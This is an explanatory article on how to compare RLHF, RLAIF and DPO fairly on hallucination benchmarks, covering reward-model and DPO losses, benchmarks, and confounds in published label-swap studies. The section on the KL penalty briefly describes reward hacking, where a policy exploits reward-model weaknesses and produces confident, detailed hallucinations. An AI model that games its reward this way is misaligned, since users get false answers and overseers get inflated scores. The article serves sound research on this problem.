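# How to Compare Alignment Methods Fairly on Hallucination Benchmarks

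## Alignment methods, hallucination benchmarks and the question a comparison asks

Alignment methods are procedures for training a language model, after it has learned to predict text, to give answers closer to what people want. The best known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). One thing people want is fewer hallucinations, which are statements presented as true that are false or unsupported by the text or image in the prompt. Papers that propose a new alignment method therefore often compare its score with an older method's on a hallucination benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers.

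The gap between two such scores may come from the alignment methods, but also from differences in the starting models, the training data, the tuning effort, or the number of questions each model declined to answer. Separating these causes takes some knowledge of how the training works and what the benchmarks contain.

### From a prompt to an aligned model

The usual pipeline starts with example answers, then uses preference data, and ends with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates each stage with a single question, about who the South African president is. The question comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models.

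A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to reproduce good answers that a teacher, either a person or another model, has written for many prompts. For InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF system, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 such prompts and hired about 40 contractors to write answers and judge outputs. Researchers call the model in training the policy.

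Preference data comes next. A labeller, again a person or a model, sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark form a preference pair. In the PRISM pair, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The labeller preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but the pair does not record why. That answer had the correct name, but it was also longer and more cautious, and training on such pairs can strengthen any of these traits. Both answers also came from models other than the one a researcher would now train on them. Answers generated by the model being trained (the policy) are called on-policy data.

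A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss that training minimizes as

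$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs and $r$ the score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 points and the Zuma answer 0, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the Ramaphosa answer is $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, and the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. A reward score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a high score does not show that an answer is true.

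Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its own answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model has its reward reduced by $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about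 0.3 points.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it saw in training. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving, which researchers call reward hacking. If labellers tended to prefer confident and detailed answers, the reward model will also reward confident and detailed hallucinations.

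The most common algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of high-scoring answers while limiting how much each step can change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, and in their main models they mixed in pretraining text so that the policy would not lose existing skills.

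DPO reaches for the same objective by another route. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known mathematical result: for any given reward, the policy that maximizes the objective above is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss yields

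$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer $y$'s probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss no longer uses a separate reward model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to 0.63. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new answers during training.

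PPO and DPO thus have the same objective in theory, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the labeller's choices. In practice they can produce different policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that which method works better depends on how much data there is, how flexible the models are, and how badly the assumptions fail.

### What "RLHF", "RLAIF" and "DPO" name

Surveys and papers often list RLHF, RLAIF and DPO side by side. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites them together as techniques that reduce hallucinations. The three are not alternatives to one another, though grouping them is harmless in a reading list.

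The terms "RLHF" and "RLAIF" specify who labels the data. Feedback comes from people in RLHF and from a language model in RLAIF, which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats as the key distinction between them. "DPO" refers instead to how the policy changes in response to the labels. The DPO loss does not depend on who marked $y_w$ as the better answer, so a developer can run DPO on human labels or on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated feedback. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, accordingly classify methods by feedback, reward modelling and optimization separately.

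| | Reinforcement learning on a reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Ouyang and colleagues (PPO) | Rafailov and colleagues |
| AI labels | RLAIF with a reward model | DPO on UltraFeedback |

A result of the form "RLAIF beats DPO" usually compares two cells of this table that differ in both labeller and update rule, so the reader cannot tell which difference produced the gap. If the RLAIF system itself used DPO for its update, RLAIF and DPO are not alternatives. A researcher has to compare cells in the same column to isolate the labeller, and cells in the same row to isolate the update rule.

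"RLHF" does not specify the algorithm either, although many authors use it as shorthand for human labels plus PPO. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained both of their systems with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. They also tested a variant of RLAIF without a reward model, in which a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 and the rating is used as the reward. Two papers on "RLAIF" may therefore describe different training methods.

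### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

A hallucination can conflict with world knowledge or with a source in the prompt. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, call the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction and give an example of each kind. When they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained the answer.

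A summary can be faithful to its source document and still be false, because it may repeat an error from that document. It can also be accurate but unfaithful if it adds a true fact from elsewhere. An alignment method that teaches a model to stick to the supplied text may therefore reduce unfaithful statements without making the model more accurate about the world.

For models that describe images, the source is the picture. Bai and colleagues distinguish category errors (a bench that is not there), attribute errors (blossoms of the wrong colour) and relation errors (people who are in the picture but not where the description puts them). Leaving out an object usually does not count as a hallucination in this literature.

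### What the benchmarks contain

The simplest benchmarks consist of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one brief answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong and a second trainer gave the same answer as the first. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark with a similar question set, states that language models generated SimpleQA's questions, but Wei and colleagues report that ChatGPT only checked them and polished the grammar. The judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer is hallucinated, is a ChatGPT model that compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.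 "Not attempted" includes abstentions such as "I don't know".

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut this set to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), resolved conflicts between sources, balanced the answer types, and dropped questions that all the leading models they tried could answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a comparable set, FACTS Parametric. Its questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer.

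Other benchmarks score long answers claim by claim. FActScore has models write biographies, splits each biography into single claims, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. LongFact prompts models for long factual answers on many topics, and its developers check the claims through web search. Models that do well on short questions may not do well on these benchmarks. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares how each of 16 models answers the same factual questions in isolation and inside a more complex query, and finds systematic mismatches between the answers.

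Fixed-choice benchmarks avoid the need to judge free text. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and in its multiple-choice form the score depends on whether the model favours the true option. It also has a form with written answers, which Ouyang and colleagues used with human judges. In HaluEval, the model decides whether a ready-made answer contains a hallucination. This measures how well a model recognizes hallucinations, which is a different skill from not producing them.

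Many comparisons of alignment methods use image benchmarks. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about 500 photographs, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Its difficulty depends partly on which absent objects the questions mention. These may be random objects, objects that are common in general, or objects that often appear with those in the picture. CHAIR is a metric for free descriptions. It matches the objects mentioned in a description against a fixed list of 80 types and reports the share that are not in the picture. Object HalBench applies this check to detailed descriptions. MMHal-Bench has 96 image-question pairs covering topics such as attributes, counting and spatial relations, and GPT-4 rates the answers.

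The most recent text sets are SimpleQA Verified, from September 2025, and *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from December 2025, so they are the natural choice for frontier models in 2026. Haas and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that modern models score too well for it to tell them apart, but it may still separate the small models that many academic groups train. POPE leaves less room for improvement than it once did. In the results that Bai and colleagues collected, LLaVA-1.5, a common 7-billion-parameter baseline, scores between 79 and 83 on POPE's three subsets, and the newer Qwen2-VL of the same size scores between 86 and 89.

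### Finished models, whole recipes and single components

The controls needed to compare two hallucination scores depend on whether the researcher wants to know which finished model hallucinates less, which whole training recipe works better, or which single component caused the difference.

A comparison of finished models should use the same questions, prompt wording, access to search tools and judge for every model, but the models' training can differ. Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they ran OpenAI and Anthropic models on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and left most of the rest unanswered. These results are useful to someone choosing between the two products, but they are not evidence about alignment methods, because the models also differ in size,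 pretraining data and much else.

A comparison of recipes treats everything from the example answers to the final update as one package. The pretrained starting model must be the same, and each recipe needs similar amounts of compute, data collection and tuning, but its parts may differ. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 and found that, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. That improvement came from the combination of the contractors' example answers, their rankings, PPO, the KL penalty and the added pretraining text, none of which GPT-3 had received. The two percentages do not show how much of the improvement SFT would have produced by itself.

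To attribute a result to one component, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they compared human and AI labellers. Within each task, their RLHF and RLAIF policies started from the same model and trained with the same algorithm, and their reward models started from versions of the same small model and learned from the same pairs of answers. People labelled the pairs for RLHF, and a larger language model labelled them for RLAIF. The study measured the quality of summaries and dialogue, not hallucination, but the same design can be used for hallucination. A claim such as "DPO reduces hallucinations more than PPO" is about one component, so testing it requires the same starting model, prompts, preference pairs, benchmark and judge for both methods.

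A fair comparison gives both methods the same tuning budget, which is the number of settings a researcher tries before reporting a result. The settings themselves do not necessarily have to match. The best $\beta$ for DPO may not be the best for PPO, so a researcher who tunes $\beta$ for DPO and then copies it to PPO puts PPO at a disadvantage.

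## Comparing human feedback with AI feedback

The cleanest way to compare human and AI feedback is to have people and a language model label the same answer pairs, then train one policy on each set of labels, keeping the reward-model size, starting policy, algorithm and tuning budget the same. If the two policies' hallucination rates differ by more than the rates of runs that differ only in seed, the labels caused the difference.

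Where the human and AI labellers agree, the two training sets are identical, so any effect must come from the pairs they disagree on. Researchers should therefore report the agreement rate. If switching from human to AI labels changes only 5% of them, a large effect is unlikely, and not finding one is weak evidence about how the two kinds of feedback compare in general.

Many pipelines also discard pairs after labelling, for instance when the labeller rates both answers the same. People and models discard different pairs, so the two training sets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a study of safety training, compares labels from a rule-based system with labels from a judge model on the same candidate pairs. It trains a separate policy on each set of labels, using only the pairs where the judge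 gave the two answers different ranks. The comparison is still uneven because the rule-based system had already selected the candidate pairs, and the judge's labels might have done better on pairs the judge had selected.

### A label swap on summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known label swap in 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. The policy and both reward models were versions of PaLM 2 XS, an extra-small Google language model that is now several generations old. The human labels came from existing datasets, with 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 training examples each for helpful and for harmless dialogue.

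The AI labels came from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model of the same family. For the summaries, the labeller first wrote its reasoning about the two candidates. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better summary. They repeated this with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because even the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases.

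The researchers updated the policy using REINFORCE with a baseline, which subtracts the expected reward for a prompt from the reward an answer receives. An answer therefore becomes more probable only if it scores better than expected. Human evaluators then compared the results.

| Judged by human evaluators | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred over SFT | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: preferred over SFT, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
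| Helpful dialogue: preferred over SFT | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with RLHF, evaluators preferred the RLAIF summary 50% of the time and the RLAIF dialogue response 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both kinds of feedback raised the rate of harmless responses above the SFT model's 64%, but AI feedback raised it significantly more.

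The length adjustment shows why it helps to compare two policies that differ only in their labels. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF summaries 161 and SFT summaries 132. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates for summaries of equal length, RLAIF and RLHF both lost more than half of their advantage over SFT. The difference between RLAIF and RLHF hardly changed, because both wrote summaries of about the same length.

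### Invented details in the summaries

The paper's only evidence on hallucination is an informal observation and a small follow-up test. Lee and colleagues read summaries from both policies and noticed that the RLHF summaries sometimes contained plausible details that were inconsistent with the post when the RLAIF summaries did not. In one example, the RLHF summary gives the writer's age as 20, which the post neither mentions nor implies. The researchers then asked annotators to rank RLHF and RLAIF summaries of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without telling them which policy had produced each summary, and the scores did not differ significantly.

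The paper prints three examples and gives no count of cases in either direction, so this is not evidence that RLAIF hallucinates less. In another example, which the paper uses to illustrate something else, the RLAIF summary is the one with the error. A Reddit user bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr. The RLHF summary keeps the two prices separate, while the RLAIF summary gives 7,000 kr as the price of the computer.

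The blind ranking also doesn't show that the two policies hallucinate equally often. If each of the 70 examples counts as one win or one loss, a policy has to win about 44 of them for the result to differ significantly from an even split on a standard test. Invented details may also be rare. If they appeared in 10% of one policy's summaries and 5% of the other's, the first policy would hallucinate twice as often, but 70 posts would yield only about seven cases against three or four. The ranking also took coverage and coherence into account, and a summary can be inaccurate without inventing anything, for example by mixing up two people. A study of hallucination would need at least several hundred posts, and annotators who mark each unsupported statement.

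### What remained unequal

Even this design left some differences between the two sides, most obviously that the AI labeller was much larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on AI labels can be seen as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Some of RLAIF's success may therefore come from the larger model's abilities. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the example answers for SFT.

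To test this, they repeated the summary experiment with an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, the same size as the policy. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy over SFT 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeller. The difference is not significant (p = 0.07), but the p-value is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to conclude that labeller size does not matter. The small labeller was clearly worse by other measures. It agreed with the human labels on 62.7% of pairs, against 78.0% for the large one, and in 56% of cases it chose the same position when the order was swapped. The paper reports no direct comparison of RLHF with the policy trained using the small labeller, so the finding that AI feedback matches human feedback on summaries applies only to the large labeller.

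The instructions to the labeller matter too. The best prompt for summaries defined accuracy as not saying things that are absent from the post, while the simplest prompt just asked which summary was better. Lee and colleagues trained two RLAIF policies that differed only in which of these prompts produced the labels. Evaluators preferred the policy with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, a clearer difference than any they found between human and AI labels on summaries. A result for "AI feedback" is therefore a result for one model with one prompt. In a study of hallucination, people and the model should get the same written instructions. If only the model is told to check for unsupported claims, any difference in the results may come partly from the instructions.

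The researchers chose the labelling prompt by trying up to eleven versions per task and measuring how well each version's labels agreed with human labels. This was reasonable, but it gave the AI feedback some tuning that the human feedback did not receive, and the tuning required human labels.

The two kinds of labels also differed in form. A human label names a winner, whereas the AI labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. With a probability $p$ as the label and $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the reward model's loss on a pair is

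$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when the score difference $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For $p = 0.6$, the best difference is about 0.4. For a human label, $p$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even if the labeller found the two answers almost equally good. Only the AI labels therefore contain information about which pairs are close. A researcher can remove this difference between the labels by rounding the AI labels to 0 or 1, or by having several people label each pair and using the share of votes as $p$.

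For summaries, the human-feedback reward model started from plain PaLM 2 XS, while the AI-feedback one started from the version with SFT. The settings differed, but the tuning was equal because each model used the starting point that gave it higher accuracy on held-out human preferences. The researchers picked the final version of each policy by combining their own reading of a dozen examples with the judgments of an off-the-shelf language model. They used the same procedure for both policies, but a model's judgments may favour a policy that learned from another model's preferences. Human judgments would have avoided this problem, though they might have favoured RLHF in the same way.

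Comparing only the reward models, to avoid the expense of reinforcement learning, can mislead, as Lee and colleagues' results show. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human feedback was right 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI feedback 74.2%, yet their policies did equally well. The reward model trained on labels from the simplest prompt reached 77.9%, but its policy lost to the one from the detailed prompt. Accuracy on human preferences partly measures how closely a reward model imitates those labellers, and it has no fixed relation to how often the final policy hallucinates.

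### Equal numbers of labels or equal spending

Lee and colleagues used the same number of human and AI labels, but they estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. For the AI label, they assume two passes over each pair, with about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens per pass, at GPT-4's 2023 prices. For the human label, they assume 304 words of reading at the rates of Google's annotation service. The estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI labelling system.

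With equal numbers of labels, the experiment tests whether an AI label or a human label is more useful for training. A developer with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal cost. At the estimated prices, AI labels for all 92,000 summary pairs cost about $5,500 and human labels about $62,000. For $5,500, the developer could buy only about 8,200 human labels. An equal-cost comparison would therefore be between a policy trained on 92,000 AI labels and one trained on 8,200 human labels, and the first could well perform better.

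Both comparisons are needed, because if AI feedback wins at equal cost, its labels may still be individually worse and win only because there are more of them. If the two tie with equal numbers of labels, as they did on summaries, AI labels are better value for that task, unless the human labels have some benefit that the evaluation missed. The cost of each method should also include everything it needed. For AI feedback, this includes the 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task used in the prompt search, which would add $2,000 to $2,700 at the same human rate.

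The price ratio between human and AI labels may well be different for hallucination. A person can say which of two summaries reads better in about a minute, but checking the claims in a long answer against outside sources can take far longer. An AI labeller without a search tool is cheap but can judge claims only by what it learned in training, and one with search costs more per label. Researchers who compare methods at equal cost should therefore use prices for the labelling task they actually used.

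### RLAIF-V and the size of a reduction

Research on models that describe images often compares human and AI feedback, and the headline figures tend to be large. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, reports that its method reduced object hallucination by 80.7% and overall hallucination by 33.7%.

The researchers used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters as the starting policy and LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion as the labeller. The policy answered each prompt several times with different random seeds. A language model split every answer into single claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The labeller answered these questions from the image. In each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims became the preferred answer, and the policy trained on these pairs with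 DPO. The researchers repeated the cycle four times, each time with new answers from the latest policy.

The two percentages are relative reductions, meaning the drop divided by the starting rate. Yu and colleagues also trained OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model that served as its own labeller. In the table below, Object HalBench gives the share of image descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. MHumanEval gives the share of responses in which human annotators found a hallucination of any kind.

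| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | Drop in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench | 54.5% | 10.5% | 44.0 | 80.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MHumanEval | 67.1% | 44.5% | 22.6 | 33.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Object HalBench | 19.4% | 4.5% | 14.9 | 76.8% |
| OmniLMM 12B | MHumanEval | 52.7% | 35.6% | 17.1 | 32.4% |

On Object HalBench the relative reductions for the two models are nearly the same, but the drop in points is three times as large for LLaVA-1.5 because it started from a much higher rate. The drop in points is usually what matters to a user, since it is the number of hallucinated answers avoided per hundred. The relative reduction is more useful for comparing models whose starting rates differ, but it becomes unstable when the starting rate is low. Going from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction and may amount to a handful of answers. A fair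 report gives the rates before and after training and the number of prompts. MHumanEval has 146 prompts, so the 33.7% reduction means the 7B model went from about 98 hallucinated responses to 65, which is still more than four in ten.

The 80.7% reduction is relative to LLaVA-1.5 before any preference training, so it doesn't show how AI feedback compares with human feedback. The paper's main results include two models trained on human feedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, both with 13 billion parameters. RLHF-V hallucinated in 12.2% of descriptions on Object HalBench, against 10.5% for the 7B model trained on AI feedback. Relative to RLHF-V, the reduction is only about 14%, or 1.7 percentage points. The gap is wider on MHumanEval, at 55.5% against 44.5%. Neither gap can be attributed to the source of the feedback, because the methods also started from different models and used different training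 prompts and answers.

Yu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using the same policy and prompts. Training on RLHF-V's dataset, in which people had corrected the hallucinations in model answers, gave a hallucination rate of 28.5% on Object HalBench. Their own method gave 10.1% on the same prompts. The answers in the pairs also differed, however, so the gap may not be due to AI feedback alone. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* shows that none of the answers in the human dataset came from the policy, LLaVA-1.5 7B. Most came from Muffin (38.7%) and the older LLaVA 1.0 (28.8%), and each model's pattern of hallucinations on MMHal-Bench was negatively correlated with the policy's. Much of the human effort therefore went into correcting mistakes that the policy did not tend to make.

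A third run helps separate these causes. The researchers kept the AI-feedback dataset but replaced its preferred answers with the human-corrected ones, and the rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. This change reproduces 15.6 points of the 18.4-point gap between the two datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human-corrected answers differ in style from the policy's own, so the policy learns the style instead of the correction. Whatever the reason, most of the gap seems to depend on who wrote the preferred answers. How much the labels themselves contribute is unclear, because no run had people and the model label the same pairs.

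The paper also compares two ways of getting labels from a model. When the labeller checked each answer claim by claim, human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, and the policy's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 20.6%. When the labeller gave each answer one overall score instead, agreement was only 66.7% and the hallucination rate was 53.1%, hardly better than the untrained model's 54.5%. The two runs differ in more than their labels, since the scores also determine which pairs enter the training set. But the results show that AI feedback can remove most object hallucinations or almost none, depending on what the labeller is asked. Comparing human feedback with a single AI labelling procedure therefore cannot show which source is better in general.

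### Label swaps in 2025 and 2026

Searches up to October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that replaces human labels with AI labels, keeps everything else the same, and then measures hallucination. Some recent work comes close in some respects.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) held the answer pairs fixed and varied the quality of the labels. They took datasets with human labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI labeller, and restored the human labels for a fifth of the data. GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries from DPO on the original human labels to reference summaries 80.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for DPO on the mixed labels.

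This need not conflict with the earlier tie on summaries, where the AI labels differed from the human ones on 22% of the pairs that Lee and colleagues checked. A capable model that disagrees with a person may have noticed something the person missed, whereas a random flip carries no information about the answers. Human labellers also disagree among themselves, and Lee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73 to 77% on the same kind of data. Random flips are therefore a poor model of AI feedback, and for hallucination they leave out the most worrying case, a labeller that consistently prefers detailed answers whether or not the details are true.

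In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues used a small language model as the AI labeller and a larger one in place of the human labellers. DPO on the larger model's labels won 83.7% of comparisons, and DPO on the mixture won 72.3%. The larger model also judged these comparisons, which gave an advantage to the policy trained on its labels. A policy gets the same advantage on a hallucination benchmark if the AI labeller is also the judge, or perhaps even if the two are different models from the same family.

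*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) targets hallucination with a method that swaps the preference labels in pairs where the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual. Swapping alone would be a good test of how labels affect hallucination. However, the method also changes the DPO loss and adds synthetic answers, so a comparison with ordinary DPO measures the combined effect of all three changes.

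The data for a proper test may already exist. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how to decide which pairs people should label and which a model should label, using MultiPref, a new dataset of about 10,000 instances with labels from both. The paper found that a well-chosen mixture produced better reward models than either source alone, whereas Lee and colleagues had seen no gain from simply combining the two. Neither result concerns hallucination, but a researcher could train one policy on MultiPref's human labels and another on its AI labels, then test both on a factual benchmark with a judge unrelated to the labeller.

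The comparison would benefit from a third policy, trained on labels for the same pairs from a second group of people. If switching between the two groups changes the hallucination rate as much as replacing people with a model does, the gap between RLHF and RLAIF is no larger than the ordinary variation between human labellers.

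## Starting model, example answers and preference data

Two alignment methods can use the same labeller and still receive different inputs. One may start from a stronger model, use example answers from a better teacher, or use preference pairs that suit its policy better. Researchers who compare only the final scores attribute the effects of these differences to the method.

The starting model can affect a hallucination score more than the alignment method does. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. They used MMHalBench-V, their version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also sees the image. Before any preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.75 out of 6, the 13-billion model 3.18 and the 34-billion model 3.46. DPO on VLFeedback, a public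 dataset of 80,000 examples, raised the smallest model's score to 2.99. Researchers who applied an ineffective new method to the 13-billion model and compared its score with that 2.99 would still report a gain of 0.19.

Two model releases of the same size can also respond differently to the same data. In the paper introducing POVID, another preference dataset, every dataset tested improved LLaVA 1.5 on MM-Vet, a test of visual knowledge and reasoning. When Amirloo and colleagues trained the stronger LLaVA 1.6 on three public datasets, all three resulting models scored below the original on that test.

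### A weak teacher and a strong labeller

Many public training recipes take their example answers from GPT-3.5 and their preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. If a model improves after training on the GPT-4 labels, the reason may be that learning from preferences is more effective than imitating answers, or that the model would benefit from any training data from GPT-4.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues separated the two in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They had GPT-4 answer prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with answers from GPT-3.5. They then trained several pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in four ways.

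| Example answers for SFT | Preference training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Starting point for the comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4 labels on the other 90% | Better, in some cases by more than 10 points |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 answers plus GPT-4 labels |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4 labels on the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

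The outcomes are win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The win rate is the share of instructions on which a judge model rates the new model's answer above one from an older GPT-3 model. The SFT stage before DPO used only 10% of the prompts because more example answers had brought little further improvement in a separate test.

Plain SFT on GPT-4 answers matched or beat the full pipeline for every pretrained model. This result is more convincing because two design choices favoured preference training. GPT-4 was both labeller and judge, with the same instructions in both roles, so DPO trained directly for the judge's preferences. Each preference pair also contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, because this worked better than two answers from the policy. The result also held when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher, labeller and judge.

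Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions of different quality. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The student can learn from labels which of its own choices are better, but few or none of them are as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher gives a higher average reward than learning from the labels, even though the labels contain no errors.

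The study measured win rates, and its result may not carry over to hallucination. A small model that imitates GPT-4 can pick up its confident, detailed style without the knowledge behind it, which could increase both hallucinations and the win rate. The study also warns against extending the result to human feedback. People who write example answers in bulk may not write very good ones, and they can often recognize a better answer than they would produce. In that case, preference labels contain information that the example answers lack, and there is good evidence that RLHF improves on SFT with human-written answers.

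*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its DPO pipeline, a model writes its own questions, answers and grading criteria. Replacing the model's answers with a stronger teacher's made the DPO result worse, but SFT on the teacher's best answers slightly outperformed the original pipeline.

A fair comparison needs the same teacher, and preferably the same example answers, for both methods. Teachers of similar strength are not enough. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same questions scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt. The student of the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored lowest. After reinforcement learning, the choice of teacher made little difference on CL-bench, but on a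 related benchmark one student still scored 13.8 and another 9.1.

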